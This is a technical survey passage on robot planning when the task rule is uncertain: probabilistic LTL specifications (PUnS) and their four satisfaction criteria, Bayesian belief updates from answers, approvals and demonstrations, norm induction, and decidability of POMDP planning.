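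Shah and colleagues studied this case in their work on planning with uncertain specifications (PUnS). They take a world with known labels and a fixed belief $P(\varphi)$ over a finite set of LTL formulas, and look for a policy that satisfies the belief. Each formula must combine a part that a finite trace can confirm with a part that a finite trace can refute, as rules A, B and C do.

LTL defines what it means for a trace to satisfy a formula, but not what it means to satisfy a probability distribution over formulas. Shah and colleagues propose four definitions to choose from, depending on the application.

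### Four ways to satisfy a belief

Write $\mathbb{1}(\tau \models \varphi)$ for a score of 1 if the trace $\tau$ satisfies $\varphi$ and $-1$ if it doesn't. Each criterion gives the whole trace a score $J(\tau)$:

- Most likely: $J(\tau) = \mathbb{1}(\tau \models \varphi^*)$, where $\varphi^*$ is the most probable formula.
- Maximum coverage: $J(\tau) = \sum_{\varphi} \mathbb{1}(\tau \models \varphi)$, which counts formulas and ignores their probabilities.
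- Minimum regret: $J(\tau) = \sum_{\varphi} P(\varphi)\,\mathbb{1}(\tau \models \varphi)$, which weights each formula by its probability.
- Chance-constrained: $J(\tau) = \sum_{\varphi \in \Phi_\delta} P(\varphi)\,\mathbb{1}(\tau \models \varphi)$. The designer picks a tolerated probability of failure $\delta$, and the planner fills the set $\Phi_\delta$ with the most probable formulas until their total reaches $1-\delta$.

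Shah and colleagues suggest maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts, and minimum regret when an algorithm has inferred them from demonstrations. The other two criteria save computation when a few formulas hold most of the probability.

### From a criterion to one MDP

Each of the four scores is a reward that depends on the entire trace. Shah and colleagues turn each one into an ordinary reward with the parallel automata described earlier. They label each automaton state with what the rest of the trace must satisfy, so the label for rule A's "desk visited" state is $\mathsf{F}d$ and the label for its "violated" state is "false".

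The compiled MDP gives a reward of $J$ only when every formula has reached a final verdict. If rules A and B have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, then under minimum regret, delivering via the desk ends in a state with reward $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$, and delivering directly ends in one with reward $-0.4$. Under maximum coverage, the states and transitions would be the same, but both rewards would be 0. Under the most-likely and chance-constrained criteria, the planner can also leave out the automata of the formulas those criteria exclude.

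Since the result is a standard MDP, any reinforcement learning algorithm for MDPs can solve it. Because the automata are deterministic, each time the robot makes a physical move, the learner can also work out where that move would have led from every other combination of automaton states and update its estimates for all of them. In the dinner-table task described below, these extra updates made learning faster and less variable between training runs.

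The compiled reward differs from the stated criteria for runs that never finish, which could matter. The definitions of $J$ give such a run $-1$ for every formula it leaves unsatisfied, but the compiled MDP gives it 0. Suppose three rules are equally likely and no run can satisfy more than one. The best finished run scores $\tfrac13 - \tfrac23 = -\tfrac13$, so the agent does better by never finishing. This is an inference from the definitions, not something Shah and colleagues observed. Giving 0 instead of $-1$ for an unsatisfied formula, as the delivery example does, removes the problem.

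### Hedging between rules A and C

Suppose rule A has probability 0.7 and rule C has 0.3. Going via the desk satisfies both, so it earns 0.95 whichever rule is true. Going straight to the recipient earns 1 under C and nothing under A, which averages 0.30. The robot should take the detour, and it doesn't need to know which rule applies. Ankit Shah told MIT News that a robot using PUnS is "essentially hedging its bets".

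If $p$ is the probability of A, the direct route is worth $1-p$ and the detour is worth 0.95, so the detour is better whenever $p$ is above 0.05. A robot whose estimate of $p$ is badly wrong will therefore usually still pick the right route.

This tolerance is useful because the numbers often don't measure what the user wants. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator that turns one sentence into several scored formulas in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL with explicit time limits. One example sentence tells a robot to reach either of two regions within ten seconds "while avoiding" a third. The reading that applies the avoidance condition only to the second destination scores 0.68, and the reading that applies it to both scores 0.32. For a longer sentence, the two leading readings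 score 0.50 and 0.48. The scores reflect how a grammar parser ranks the readings, so a gap of 0.02 is a poor reason to discard one. In both sentences, though, the stricter of the two leading readings implies the looser one, so a robot that can satisfy the stricter reading doesn't need to choose between them.

Fushimi and colleagues instead propose showing the user the candidate formulas and the trajectories they lead to, and letting the user pick one before execution. This takes some of the user's attention, but it also works when hedging takes a lot of effort or the time limit rules it out.

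All four criteria lead to the detour when A has probability 0.7 and C has 0.3, but they differ when the probabilities are swapped. The most-likely criterion then uses only C, so if the detour is penalized, the robot goes straight to the recipient and averages 0.70. The chance-constrained criterion with $\delta = 0.3$ also drops A and leads to the same choice. Under minimum regret and maximum coverage, the robot still takes the detour and averages 0.95.

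In their later paper on interactive training, Shah and colleagues use a table-setting example with the same structure and probabilities. With probability 0.7 the robot only has to put out a bowl, and with probability 0.3 it has to put out a plate first. Both formulas forbid the fork, and placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both. They note that if only the bowl was required, the robot has given up flexibility unnecessarily. The delivery robot has the same problem if C is true. It loses 0.05 by visiting the desk unnecessarily and, with a fixed belief, will lose it again on every later delivery.

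### When no run satisfies both rules

Rules A and B leave no room for hedging. With A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, the criteria recommend the following, where the last column gives the average payoff after the cost of the detour:

| Criterion | Recommended route | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Via the desk | 0.65 |
| Maximum coverage | Either; direct once the detour has a cost | 0.30 |
| Minimum regret | Via the desk | 0.65 |
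| Chance-constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ | Via the desk | 0.65 |
| Chance-constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | Via the desk | 0.65 |

Maximum coverage does badly because each route satisfies exactly one formula, and the criterion does not weight the formulas by probability, even though one is more than twice as probable as the other. The routes therefore tie on coverage, and the small penalty for the detour breaks the tie.

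The last row shows that the name "chance-constrained" suggests a stronger guarantee than the criterion provides. With $\delta = 0.1$, the planner keeps both formulas, weights them by probability and goes via the desk, which breaks the true rule with probability 0.3. $\delta$ limits the total probability of the formulas the planner may ignore. It limits the probability of failure only if some policy is certain to satisfy every formula the planner keeps, and the criterion doesn't indicate when no such policy exists.

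### Which criterion fits a hidden true formula?

If one candidate is true and $P$ is the robot's belief about which, the quantity to maximise is the probability of satisfying the true one. That is the total probability of the formulas that the trace satisfies. Shah and colleagues show that it is a rescaled version of the minimum-regret score:

$$P(\text{the trace satisfies the true formula}) = \tfrac12\big(1 + J(\tau)\big)$$

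For the detour between A and B, $J = 0.4$ correctly gives 0.7. Minimizing regret is therefore equivalent to solving the hidden-formula POMDP without observations. The rescaling doesn't change which run is best, unless the model also includes costs. Subtracting the 0.05 detour cost directly from $J$ halves its importance, because satisfying a formula instead of violating it is now worth 2 rather than 1. The robot would then go via the desk when $p$ is above 0.5125, instead of 0.525.

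The name makes sense if we compare the robot with one that knows the rule. The informed robot would earn 0.95 under A and 1 under C, which averages 0.965 when A has probability 0.7 and C has probability 0.3. The detour's average payoff is 0.015 lower than that, and the direct route's is 0.665 lower. These differences are the expected regrets. Because every run's average payoff is subtracted from the same 0.965, the run with the highest average always has the lowest expected regret.

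This is an established result for ordinary reward functions. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives it from the fact that a policy's value is linear in the rewards, so the policy with the least expected regret is optimal for the average reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) generalises an earlier result by Ramachandran and Amir to show that maximising return under the average reward also maximises expected return under the full belief. Neither paper deals with temporal formulas, but the same linearity applies once the state includes the automata, because each formula's payoff is then an ordinary reward function.

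Minimax regret differs from minimum regret in that it ignores the probabilities and minimizes the largest possible regret. Across A and B, the detour's largest regret is 1.05 (it earns $-0.05$ under B, where the direct route earns 1), and the direct route's largest is 0.95. A robot that must choose one of the two routes by minimax regret therefore takes the direct route, even when A has probability 0.7.

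Each of the other three criteria maximises the probability of satisfying the true formula under a belief different from the robot's own, so in general it doesn't maximise that probability under the robot's belief. The most-likely criterion treats $\varphi^*$ as certain, maximum coverage treats all candidates as equally probable, and the chance-constrained criterion treats the formulas outside $\Phi_\delta$ as impossible. If the robot really holds the belief $P$, the only reason to use them is to save computation.

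Maximum coverage makes more sense when no single true rule is hidden from the agent. Shah and colleagues open their paper with a car that can't obey every traffic rule at once on a narrow country road and should obey as many as possible. The rules all apply, and the driver knows them. Requirements from several experts also all apply if each expert wants their own formula satisfied. Until evidence arrives, this case is mathematically indistinguishable from a uniform belief over one hidden formula. But if the recipient then announces that A is the rule, a robot that holds such a belief should raise the probability of A, while a robot serving several experts still has to count the expert who asked for B.

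### The experiments

Shah and colleagues first compared the criteria in a small synthetic world. The agent starts in the centre and can move to any of four corners, one of which ($T_0$) every formula forbids. In one test, three formulas each required a visit to a different one of the other corners, $W_0$, $W_1$ and $W_2$, with probabilities 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35 respectively. The agent trained on the most likely formula always visited $W_0$ and treated the other two as optional. The agents trained on minimum regret and maximum coverage visited all three. With $\delta = 0.3$, the chance-constrained planner dropped the formula for $W_1$, and its agent always visited $W_0$ and $W_2$.

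Another test used conflicting formulas. One with probability 0.8 required a visit to $W_2$, and two others, with probabilities 0.05 and 0.15, forbade it. Minimum regret sent the agent to $W_2$. Maximum coverage satisfied the two improbable formulas but not the probable one, so if exactly one of the three was true, its agent would fail 80% of the time. Maximum coverage counts each formula equally, so its result can change when an unlikely rule is split into two variants.

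These tests mainly confirm that agents do what their reward functions ask. The dinner-table experiment is more informative, because its belief came from data. The task was to place eight objects, of which the dinner plate, small plate and bowl had to go down in that order, which leaves 6,720 valid orderings. An inference algorithm produced the belief from 30 human demonstrations. Shah and colleagues had 71, but chose the belief from 30 because it was the most uncertain. It covered 25 formulas, and the true one was only the fourth most probable. In the simulation used for training, each attempt to place an object succeeded 80% of the time. They then ran each trained policy 20 times on a robot arm and 20,000 times in simulation:

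| Criterion | Formulas used | Successful runs on the robot (of 20) | Successful runs in simulation (of 20,000) | Different orderings in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 20 | 19,997 | 1,962 |
| Chance-constrained, $\delta = 0.1$ | 4 | 20 | 19,995 | 4,253 |
| Chance-constrained, $\delta = 0.3$ | 3 | 20 | 19,987 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 12 | 9,920 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the true ordering constraints, and its policy failed about half the time, roughly what we would expect if the robot placed two of the objects in random order. The row for $\delta = 0.3$ is more surprising. That policy used only the three most probable formulas, which did not include the true one, yet it failed just 13 times in 20,000. Presumably the three formulas together contained all the constraints that mattered, so hedging across them protected the robot even against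 a rule the planner had left out.

Shah and colleagues describe the results as a trade-off between risk and "creativity", because the minimum-regret policy made the fewest errors but used the fewest orderings. This seems right for the first three rows, but some of the most-likely policy's variety comes from errors, since it produced 10,215 orderings and only 6,720 are valid.

In his thesis, *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, Shah (2021) attributes the low error rate to policies that satisfy as many of the candidate specifications as possible at once. The dinner table suited this approach because its 25 formulas overlapped so much. The inference method favours formulas that the demonstrations satisfy, so a run that copies a demonstration should satisfy most of them. The candidates were related more like A and C than like A and B. Conflicts seem more likely when the candidates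 come from an ambiguous instruction or from people who disagree, and the experiment provides little evidence about those cases.

### What a fixed belief buys and what it leaves out

A fixed belief makes the planning problem much simpler. The designer doesn't have to model how probable each remark or gesture would be under each formula, and such a model could easily be wrong. The robot never interrupts anyone. The policy is also easier to check, because an engineer with a model of the world can calculate, before the robot moves, how likely the policy is to satisfy each candidate. For the detour, those probabilities are 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. If the robot's owner sees the zero and knows that B is a serious possibility, they can step in before anything goes wrong. When one run can satisfy all the candidates with little effort, a fixed belief may well be all the robot needs.

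The PUnS formulation has no observation model, so it can't assign value to the information an action reveals. Suppose the building had a telephone, and the robot could call the recipient to learn which rule is true, for a penalty of 0.01. In the PUnS model, the call would incur the penalty without changing the world, the automata or the probabilities, so the robot would never make it under any of the four criteria.

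Between A and C this hardly matters, because the detour's expected regret is only 0.015. Between A and B, the best run has an expected regret of 0.315, more than thirty times the penalty for making a phone call. The robot still doesn't call. It goes via the desk and breaks the true rule with probability 0.3.

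## How does the agent update its belief about the rule during execution?

Suppose the delivery robot phones the recipient, who says that rule A applies. To use the answer, the robot needs a prior belief $\beta_0$ and an observation model.

### Where the initial belief comes from

A robot can form its first belief by watching people do the task. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, use demonstrations to infer a probability distribution over LTL formulas. They consider only formulas with three parts:

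$$\varphi = \varphi_{global} \wedge \varphi_{eventual} \wedge \varphi_{order}$$

The first part lists conditions that must hold at every step, the second lists subtasks that the robot must eventually complete, and the third lists pairs of subtasks that must happen in a particular order. All three delivery rules fit this template. $\mathsf{F}d$ is a subtask to complete, $\mathsf{G}\neg b$ is a condition for every step, and $\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ b$ is an ordering. Unless a designer builds the time limit into a label, a rule such as "deliver within five minutes of leaving the desk" doesn't fit, so its prior probability is zero. No later evidence can change that, because Bayes' rule only multiplies existing probabilities.

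The prior over the remaining formulas comes from a random process that includes each possible condition and subtask with a fixed probability and then draws an ordering. The ordering can be a single chain, several separate chains, or a set of trees in which each subtask comes before everything below it. If the designer knows which kind of ordering suits the task, the robot needs fewer demonstrations.

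The robot also needs to know how probable a demonstration is under each formula. The true probability depends on the demonstrator and the surroundings, so Shah and colleagues substitute a likelihood that depends only on the formula and whether the demonstration satisfies it. The $N$ clauses of a formula can be true or false in $2^N$ combinations, and the formula is satisfied only when all of them are true. If all combinations are equally probable, a random trace satisfies the formula with probability $1/2^N$. A demonstrator following a formula with many clauses therefore has fewer traces to choose from, so each of those traces is more probable. The likelihood of a demonstration is proportional to $2^N$ if it satisfies the formula, and to a tiny constant $\epsilon$ if it doesn't. This is a version of the size principle, which favours the more restrictive of two hypotheses when both fit the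 data.

In the delivery example, rule A has two clauses and rule C has one. A demonstration that goes via the desk satisfies both rules, so it doubles the odds of A against C, and it almost eliminates B. After three such demonstrations the odds have grown eightfold, so if A and C started equally probable, A now has a probability of 0.89. This is reasonable, because under C we would expect the demonstrator to skip the desk sometimes. But if the demonstrator stops there out of habit, the robot becomes confident in a requirement that doesn't exist.

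The likelihood also depends on how the formula is written. The clause $\neg d\ \mathsf{U}\ b$ already implies that the robot visits the desk at some point, so adding $\mathsf{F}b$ to rule A doesn't change its meaning. But it raises the clause count from two to three and doubles the likelihood of every demonstration that satisfies the rule. This effect follows from the definitions and may matter little in practice. Shah and colleagues report more than 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications in a synthetic domain and a real table-setting task.

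When the robot has only a sentence describing the rule, a planner could get $\beta_0$ from the translator that Fushimi and colleagues built. The translator keeps up to 40 grammatical analyses of a sentence, converts each one into a formula, and adds up the scores of analyses that give the same formula. Dividing each formula's score by the total gives numbers that sum to 1, which the planner could use as $\beta_0$. In a test on 12 sentences, the translator produced one formula for each of the seven unambiguous sentences and two to five for each of the five ambiguous ones, exactly matching the readings that the researchers had identified by hand. Given the five ambiguous sentences, ChatGPT returned 14 formulas, of which 11 were correct, and missed both readings of one sentence. The test is small, and the researchers chose sentences of the kind that their templates cover.

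A system can also resolve the ambiguity before the robot starts. In *ConformalNL2LTL*, Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues (2025) have a language model build one LTL formula piece by piece. At each step, their system constructs a set of possible next pieces that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has more than one member, the system consults a second language model and then, if necessary, the user. They report success rates as high as 99%, with user intervention as low as 0.378%. The output includes no probabilities for alternative formulas, so the robot has no belief to update if the translation is wrong.

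### A single update

Write $Z_i(o)$ for $Z(o \mid i, s', \mathbf{q}', a)$, the probability of evidence $o$ if formula $i$ is the true one. Each time evidence arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every candidate by its $Z_i(o)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. An agent that tracks a moving object also has to predict where the object has gone between observations. The true formula never changes, so that step is unnecessary here. The odds between any two candidates after $t$ pieces of evidence are therefore a running product:

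$$\frac{\beta_t(A)}{\beta_t(B)}=\frac{\beta_0(A)}{\beta_0(B)}\times\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{Z_A(o_k)}{Z_B(o_k)}$$

Suppose A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.3, and the recipient's answer is correct with probability 0.9 whichever rule is true:

| Answer | Probability of this answer | Probability of A afterwards | Probability of B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$ | $0.63/0.66 \approx 0.955$ | 0.045 |
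| "B" | $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$ | $0.07/0.34 \approx 0.206$ | 0.794 |

The answer "B" leaves the robot less certain than the answer "A" would, because it contradicts what the robot already believed. "B" still changes the route, because the resulting belief of 0.206 is well below the 0.525 threshold for going via the desk.

The average of the two possible updated probabilities of A, weighted by how probable each answer is, is $0.66 \times 0.955 + 0.34 \times 0.206 = 0.7$, the probability the robot started with. The average equals the starting probability for any observation, provided the robot predicts the observation with the same model it uses for updating. The robot can therefore expect to become more certain by asking, but it can't expect asking to raise the probability of A.

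Each answer multiplies or divides the odds of A by nine. Two "A" answers would raise the probability of A to 0.995 only if their errors are independent. A recipient who has misread the instructions will probably make the same mistake twice. In that case, the second answer adds almost no information, and the belief should stay near 0.955. To represent this, the modeller can add the recipient's confusion to the hidden state, so that the robot updates its beliefs about the rule and the recipient together.

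With these odds, the robot needs several correct answers to overcome a badly wrong prior. In one of Fushimi and colleagues' sentences, a robot must reach one region and then another "while avoiding" a third. Their translator gives a probability of 0.99 to the reading in which the robot must avoid the third region only on the second leg, and 0.01 to the reading in which it must avoid that region throughout. If a planner used these numbers as its prior and the user meant the second reading, the robot would still give that reading a probability of only 0.46 after two correct answers. A third would raise it to 0.88.

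### Answers and approvals while the robot works

A question may separate only some of the candidates. If the robot asks whether it must stop at the desk, the correct answer is "yes" under A and "no" under both B and C. Hearing "no" lowers the probability of A, but if the recipient is equally reliable under B and C, the ratio between their probabilities stays the same.

People also respond, unprompted, to what a robot is doing. Woodward and Wood designed their experiment around these responses. The teacher wanted one of three balls to be at one of four distances from another ball, which makes 24 possible tasks. The teacher could only press the space bar to signal approval. The robot, simulated on a screen, could light up a ball as if to ask whether it was the one to move, or pick up a ball and slide it to different distances.

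The robot can't observe why the teacher pressed, so the hidden state includes the teacher's reason for pressing as well as the task. The teacher may be approving the ball to move, the ball to measure from or the distance, or may have pressed by mistake. In each half-second step, a mistaken press has probability 0.005. When the robot lights the correct ball, the probability of an approving press rises over two seconds to 0.1 per step. Woodward and Wood set these numbers by intuition.

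If we ignore the other reasons for pressing, a press at that peak is 21 times as probable when the robot has lit the correct ball as when it hasn't (0.105 against 0.005). Silence is much weaker evidence. One silent step at the peak is about 0.9 times as probable with the correct ball lit as with a wrong one, so it takes nearly thirty silent steps, or about 15 seconds, to cancel one press. In one trial, the teacher pressed by mistake after three seconds, while the robot was lighting ball 1. The robot picked up that ball and began exploring tasks involving it. When no more presses came, the probability that the press was a mistake gradually rose, and at 36 seconds the robot put the ball down and looked for another.

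All 22 teachers reported that the POMDP robot had worked out the right task, and its uncertainty fell to near zero in less than a minute in every trial. The teachers also taught a robot controlled by a hidden person, and rated its intelligence at an average of 9.30 out of 10, compared with 8.26 for the POMDP robot, though Woodward and Wood say the difference was not significant. The person was also faster, partly because they often declared the task known after a single press at the final position, whereas the POMDP robot had to be more than 98% sure and waited for a second press in case the first was a mistake.

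Woodward and Wood's task involves no order or timing. With a temporal rule, the meaning of an approval depends on what the robot has already done. The recipient's approval as the robot arrives at the door favours A over B if the robot has been to the desk, and B over A if it hasn't. The observation model can represent this difference because $Z$ depends on the automaton states.

### Verdicts on a whole run

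In Shah and colleagues' later work on interactive training, the evidence is a teacher's verdict on a complete run. They assume that the teacher is never wrong. To allow for a teacher who errs with probability $\eta$, we can write

$$P(\text{reject}\mid\varphi,\tau)=\begin{cases}1-\eta & \text{if } \tau \text{ violates } \varphi\\ \eta & \text{if } \tau \text{ satisfies } \varphi\end{cases}$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and a belief of 0.7 in rule A, the agent raises its belief in rule B to 0.794 when the teacher rejects a run that went via the desk. The spoken answer "B" had the same effect because its likelihoods were the same, but the teacher's verdict comes after the run is finished, so it can only improve tomorrow's delivery.

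Some rules let the teacher object earlier. The robot breaks B as soon as it reaches the desk, so a teacher who is watching can object immediately. But under C, a robot that hasn't delivered yet may still deliver, so the teacher can't be sure it has failed until the run ends.

A rejection at the end also doesn't show which step was wrong. Suppose there is a fourth candidate, "deliver without using the lift", and the robot took the lift, stopped at the desk and then delivered. If the teacher rejects the run, the mistake could have been the lift or the desk. An objection as the robot stepped into the lift would have identified the lift as the mistake. Each verdict has only two possible values, so even with a perfect teacher and ideally chosen runs, a robot needs at least five verdicts to single out one formula from 25 candidates.

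Some verdicts provide no information. If the robot is unsure between A and C and goes via the desk to be safe, the teacher will approve under either rule, so with the likelihood above, the probability of A stays at 0.7. A robot that always hedges this way will never find out whether it needed to visit the desk.

Shah and colleagues use a different likelihood. They apply the size principle to every accepted run, and a similar argument to every rejected one. Of the $2^N$ combinations of clauses, $2^N - 1$ contain at least one false clause, so a rejected run has a likelihood proportional to $2^N/(2^N-1)$ under a formula it violates, and to $\epsilon$ under a formula it satisfies. (The printed ratio for two formulas has $2^{N_1}$ in one place where this argument gives $2^{N_2}$, presumably a misprint.)

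This makes sense when the teacher has chosen the run as an example, but it seems wrong when the robot has chosen it. Suppose the robot goes via the desk to satisfy both A and C, and the teacher approves. The size principle doubles the odds of A, raising its probability from 0.7 to 0.82, and a second approved delivery raises it to 0.90. The robot has become confident that the desk is compulsory because it chose to go there. This is an inference from the published likelihood, and Shah and colleagues don't report it happening. They describe a run that satisfies every candidate rule as uninformative, which is hard to reconcile with a likelihood that doubles the odds. Their training method limits the problem by having the robot perform runs whose acceptability is uncertain.

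Shah and colleagues tested the method in a simulated world with up to five places to visit and five to avoid. For each trial they drew the true formula at random and gave the learner two demonstrations. The learner then received between one and six further runs, with 200 trials for each number. The further runs were either ones the learner chose because it was uncertain about them, runs of random actions, or more demonstrations. The learner ended up about equally certain with chosen runs as with extra demonstrations, but its belief was closer to the truth with chosen runs. The extra demonstrations sometimes made it confident in the wrong formula. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happened because repeated, identical demonstrations favoured formulas that were too strict, the same problem as with the habitual visitor to the desk.

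In the user study, 27 people taught a robot to set a table, 15 of them in person and 12 remotely. Each person gave two demonstrations and judged three runs. Shah and colleagues measured similarity as the number of clauses two formulas share divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over the robot's belief. The median similarity was 0.83. In one task, all five objects had to go on the table, three of them in a fixed order, and the most probable formula was exactly right for 14 of 21 people. In the other, the fork and knife were optional and the small plate had to stay off the table, and the most probable formula was right for only two of six people.

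Each robot then performed three test runs, and no robot set the table incorrectly in any of the 81 runs. Planning by minimum regret presumably prevented errors by the robots whose most probable formula was wrong, as in the earlier dinner-table experiment.

### Watching others who know the rule

The robot can also learn by watching a courier who already knows the rule make her own delivery. A common way to model her is as noisily rational, which means that she usually takes the better action but sometimes doesn't. If formula $i$ is the true one, she chooses action $a$ with probability

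$$P(a\mid s,q_i,i)=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_i(s,q_i,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\lambda\,Q_i(s,q_i,a')\big)}$$

Here $Q_i$ is the expected payoff from taking that action and then acting optimally under formula $i$, and $\lambda$ controls how reliably she takes the better action. The formula is a standard one, and using it with the automaton for each candidate rule is an extension made here. Suppose the robot sees her set off for the desk:

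| | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that she goes to the desk if A is true | 0.72 | 0.99 |
| If B is true | 0.26 | 0.005 |
| If C is true | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Probability of A afterwards, starting from A 0.7 and B 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.998 |

The same observation can be moderate evidence or near proof, depending on a number the designer usually has to guess. It is much weaker evidence for distinguishing A from C, because the penalty for the detour is only 0.05 and a slightly careless courier will often take it even when she doesn't have to.

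The robot also has to keep track of the courier's progress. Her walking up to the recipient's door is strong evidence against A if she hasn't visited the desk, but is what we would expect under A if she has. A robot that sees only the last corridor can't tell these cases apart. The model assumes that she is simply doing her job, but a person who knows that a robot is watching may act to teach it.

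Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, use noisily rational behaviour to infer the norms of a whole group. Their simulated agents eat apples, which grow more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. The norms include prohibitions, such as a ban on picking apples in someone else's territory, and obligations with a deadline. For example, a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% polluted must clean it within 20 steps. A new agent considers 68 possible norms and watches three experienced agents who follow five of them. It assumes that the others know the norms, and it updates its belief after every step.

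The learner acquired most of the five norms within a 300-step episode, which Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan compare with the millions of steps needed by earlier methods without an explicit model. But it also acquired many norms that nobody was following. A norm counted as learned when its probability reached 0.95. By the end, the learner had found 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it had learned were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. When the experienced agents followed only one norm, just 6% of the norms it learned were real.

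Some of the errors came from accidental compliance. The agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move about while the river was more than 55% polluted, and it concluded that this was forbidden. The learner made the opposite error with an obligation for farmers to pay their cleaner. Its average confidence in that norm was only 0.4 after 300 steps. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples, which probably made the norm hard to obey, and failed attempts to obey a norm can look like the absence of one.

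Other errors came from updating each norm separately, as if it were the only one. The learner uses this approximation because any subset of the 68 norms could be in force, which makes $2^{68}$ possibilities. If two overlapping norms explain the same behaviour, both become more probable, although one would be enough. The delivery robot avoids this problem because its candidates are complete rules whose probabilities sum to 1, so one can become more probable only if the others become less probable in total. However, its list has to contain the complete true rule.

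In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan removed the experienced agents and left three learners to watch one another. There were no norms to discover, but the learners tried out norms they considered possible, took each other's behaviour as evidence, and came to agree on a shared set. Many of these norms served no purpose. This was a success for a study of how norms emerge, but it would be a mistake for a robot that treats the rule as a fixed fact. If each courier stops at the desk only because the previous one did, ten couriers stopping there provide little more evidence of a rule than one.

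### Rewards and penalties

The payoff would be very informative, but the delivery robot doesn't see it until it has no decisions left. If the robot made the same delivery every day and saw its score each time, it could find the best route after one delivery. Going straight to the recipient earns 0 if A is true, and the robot would then know to visit the desk from the next day on. If the direct route earns 1, the true rule is B or C, and that route is best under both.

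*Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) studies repeated learning of this kind, with a hidden reward machine instead of a list of formulas. The agent knows how its actions affect the world and sees each reward as it arrives. It learns with $L^*$, Angluin's algorithm for reconstructing an unknown automaton from the outputs that chosen input sequences produce. The agent has to act out each sequence to observe its output. Its moves fail 5% of the time, so a planner looks for the strategy that produces the sequence in the fewest expected steps, and the agent starts again if something goes wrong.

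Once the agent has enough answers to construct a machine, it acts to maximise reward according to that machine. If it receives a reward that the machine didn't predict, it goes back to asking questions. It also needs a way to notice that a machine is wrong when acting on it never exposes the mistake. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020), an earlier version, used techniques for testing whether two machines are equivalent. In the later version, a domain expert supplies a value that the agent should be able to achieve. If the best plan under the current machine is worth less than this, the agent acts at random until it finds a contradiction. Rens and colleagues prove that, if the expert's value is achievable, the agent eventually achieves at least that value with probability 1.

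The method was tested in three small grid worlds. In the one most similar to the delivery example, a robot fetches mail or doughnuts for two offices, and learning its reward machine took an average of 6,060 queries. The other two took 835 and 850. This is far too many for a robot with one package, but unlike a verdict on a whole run, this approach lets the robot see what each step earned. The office robot earns 1 point for taking a request, 2 for picking up the item, and 3 or 4 for delivering it.

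The agent keeps a single current machine instead of a belief over possible machines, so it can't hedge between them. $L^*$ also assumes every answer is correct. If a sensor misread one reward, a Bayesian learner could treat the reading as an unlikely observation and let later evidence outweigh it, but $L^*$ would build the error into the machine.

### Reacting to evidence and planning for it

An agent can revise its belief without having planned for the evidence that changes it. The four studies of learning during or between runs differ in this respect:

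| | What is hidden | When the agent revises it | Does the agent plan for evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodward and Wood | One object placement | During the episode, every half second | Yes, 2.5 seconds ahead |
| Shah and colleagues, interactive training | An LTL formula | Between runs | Yes, it picks the next run for its verdict |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | A set of norms, some with deadlines | During the episode, after every step | No |
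| Rens and colleagues | A reward machine | Between episodes | Yes, it plans how to get the next answer |

None of the four agents both learns a temporal rule during the run and chooses actions for what they might reveal about it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent learns norms with deadlines as it goes, but it either follows whichever norms are probable enough or samples a set to follow. Sampling leads the agent to try out uncertain norms, but it doesn't choose actions to learn more about them. Woodward and Wood's robot does, but its only goal is to reduce uncertainty, and it carries out the task later.

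Planning for evidence is particularly important with temporal rules because some steps can't be undone. If a robot that only reacts to evidence gives rule A a probability of 0.7, it sets off for the desk immediately, since 0.7 is above the threshold. If the recipient calls to say "B" just after the robot arrives, the robot updates its belief correctly but can no longer satisfy B. A robot that plans for the call can wait in the corridor, where it can still satisfy either rule.

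## How hard is the planning problem, and how is it solved in practice?

The delivery example has only two rules and one detour, so we could solve its Bellman equation by hand. For POMDPs in general, no algorithm can solve some versions of the planning problem, however long it runs. Planning with a hidden rule avoids the hardest cases because the rule never changes during the run, but planners still have to approximate for anything much larger than the delivery example.

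### What no algorithm can decide

A question is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every input. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol, 2013) summarises which questions are undecidable for POMDPs with parity objectives. A parity objective gives each state a number and requires the lowest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. Every LTL formula has an automaton with a parity acceptance condition, so the results cover all of LTL on infinite runs.

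In general, no algorithm can decide whether an agent in a POMDP has a policy that satisfies its formula with probability 1, but the question is decidable for some kinds of formula. For a robot that knows its rule but works in a dark building, the question is EXPTIME-complete if the rule has the form "always eventually visit the desk". An algorithm therefore exists, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the model. If the rule has the form "from some point on, never visit the desk", the question is undecidable.

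The proofs of undecidability depend on policies with unlimited memory. For example, a robot that must repeatedly take a risky step might wait longer before each attempt, so that the risk shrinks fast enough that only finitely many attempts fail. It would need a counter with no upper limit to track these waits. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a real controller has finite memory, and prove that with this restriction the probability-1 question is EXPTIME-complete for every parity objective.

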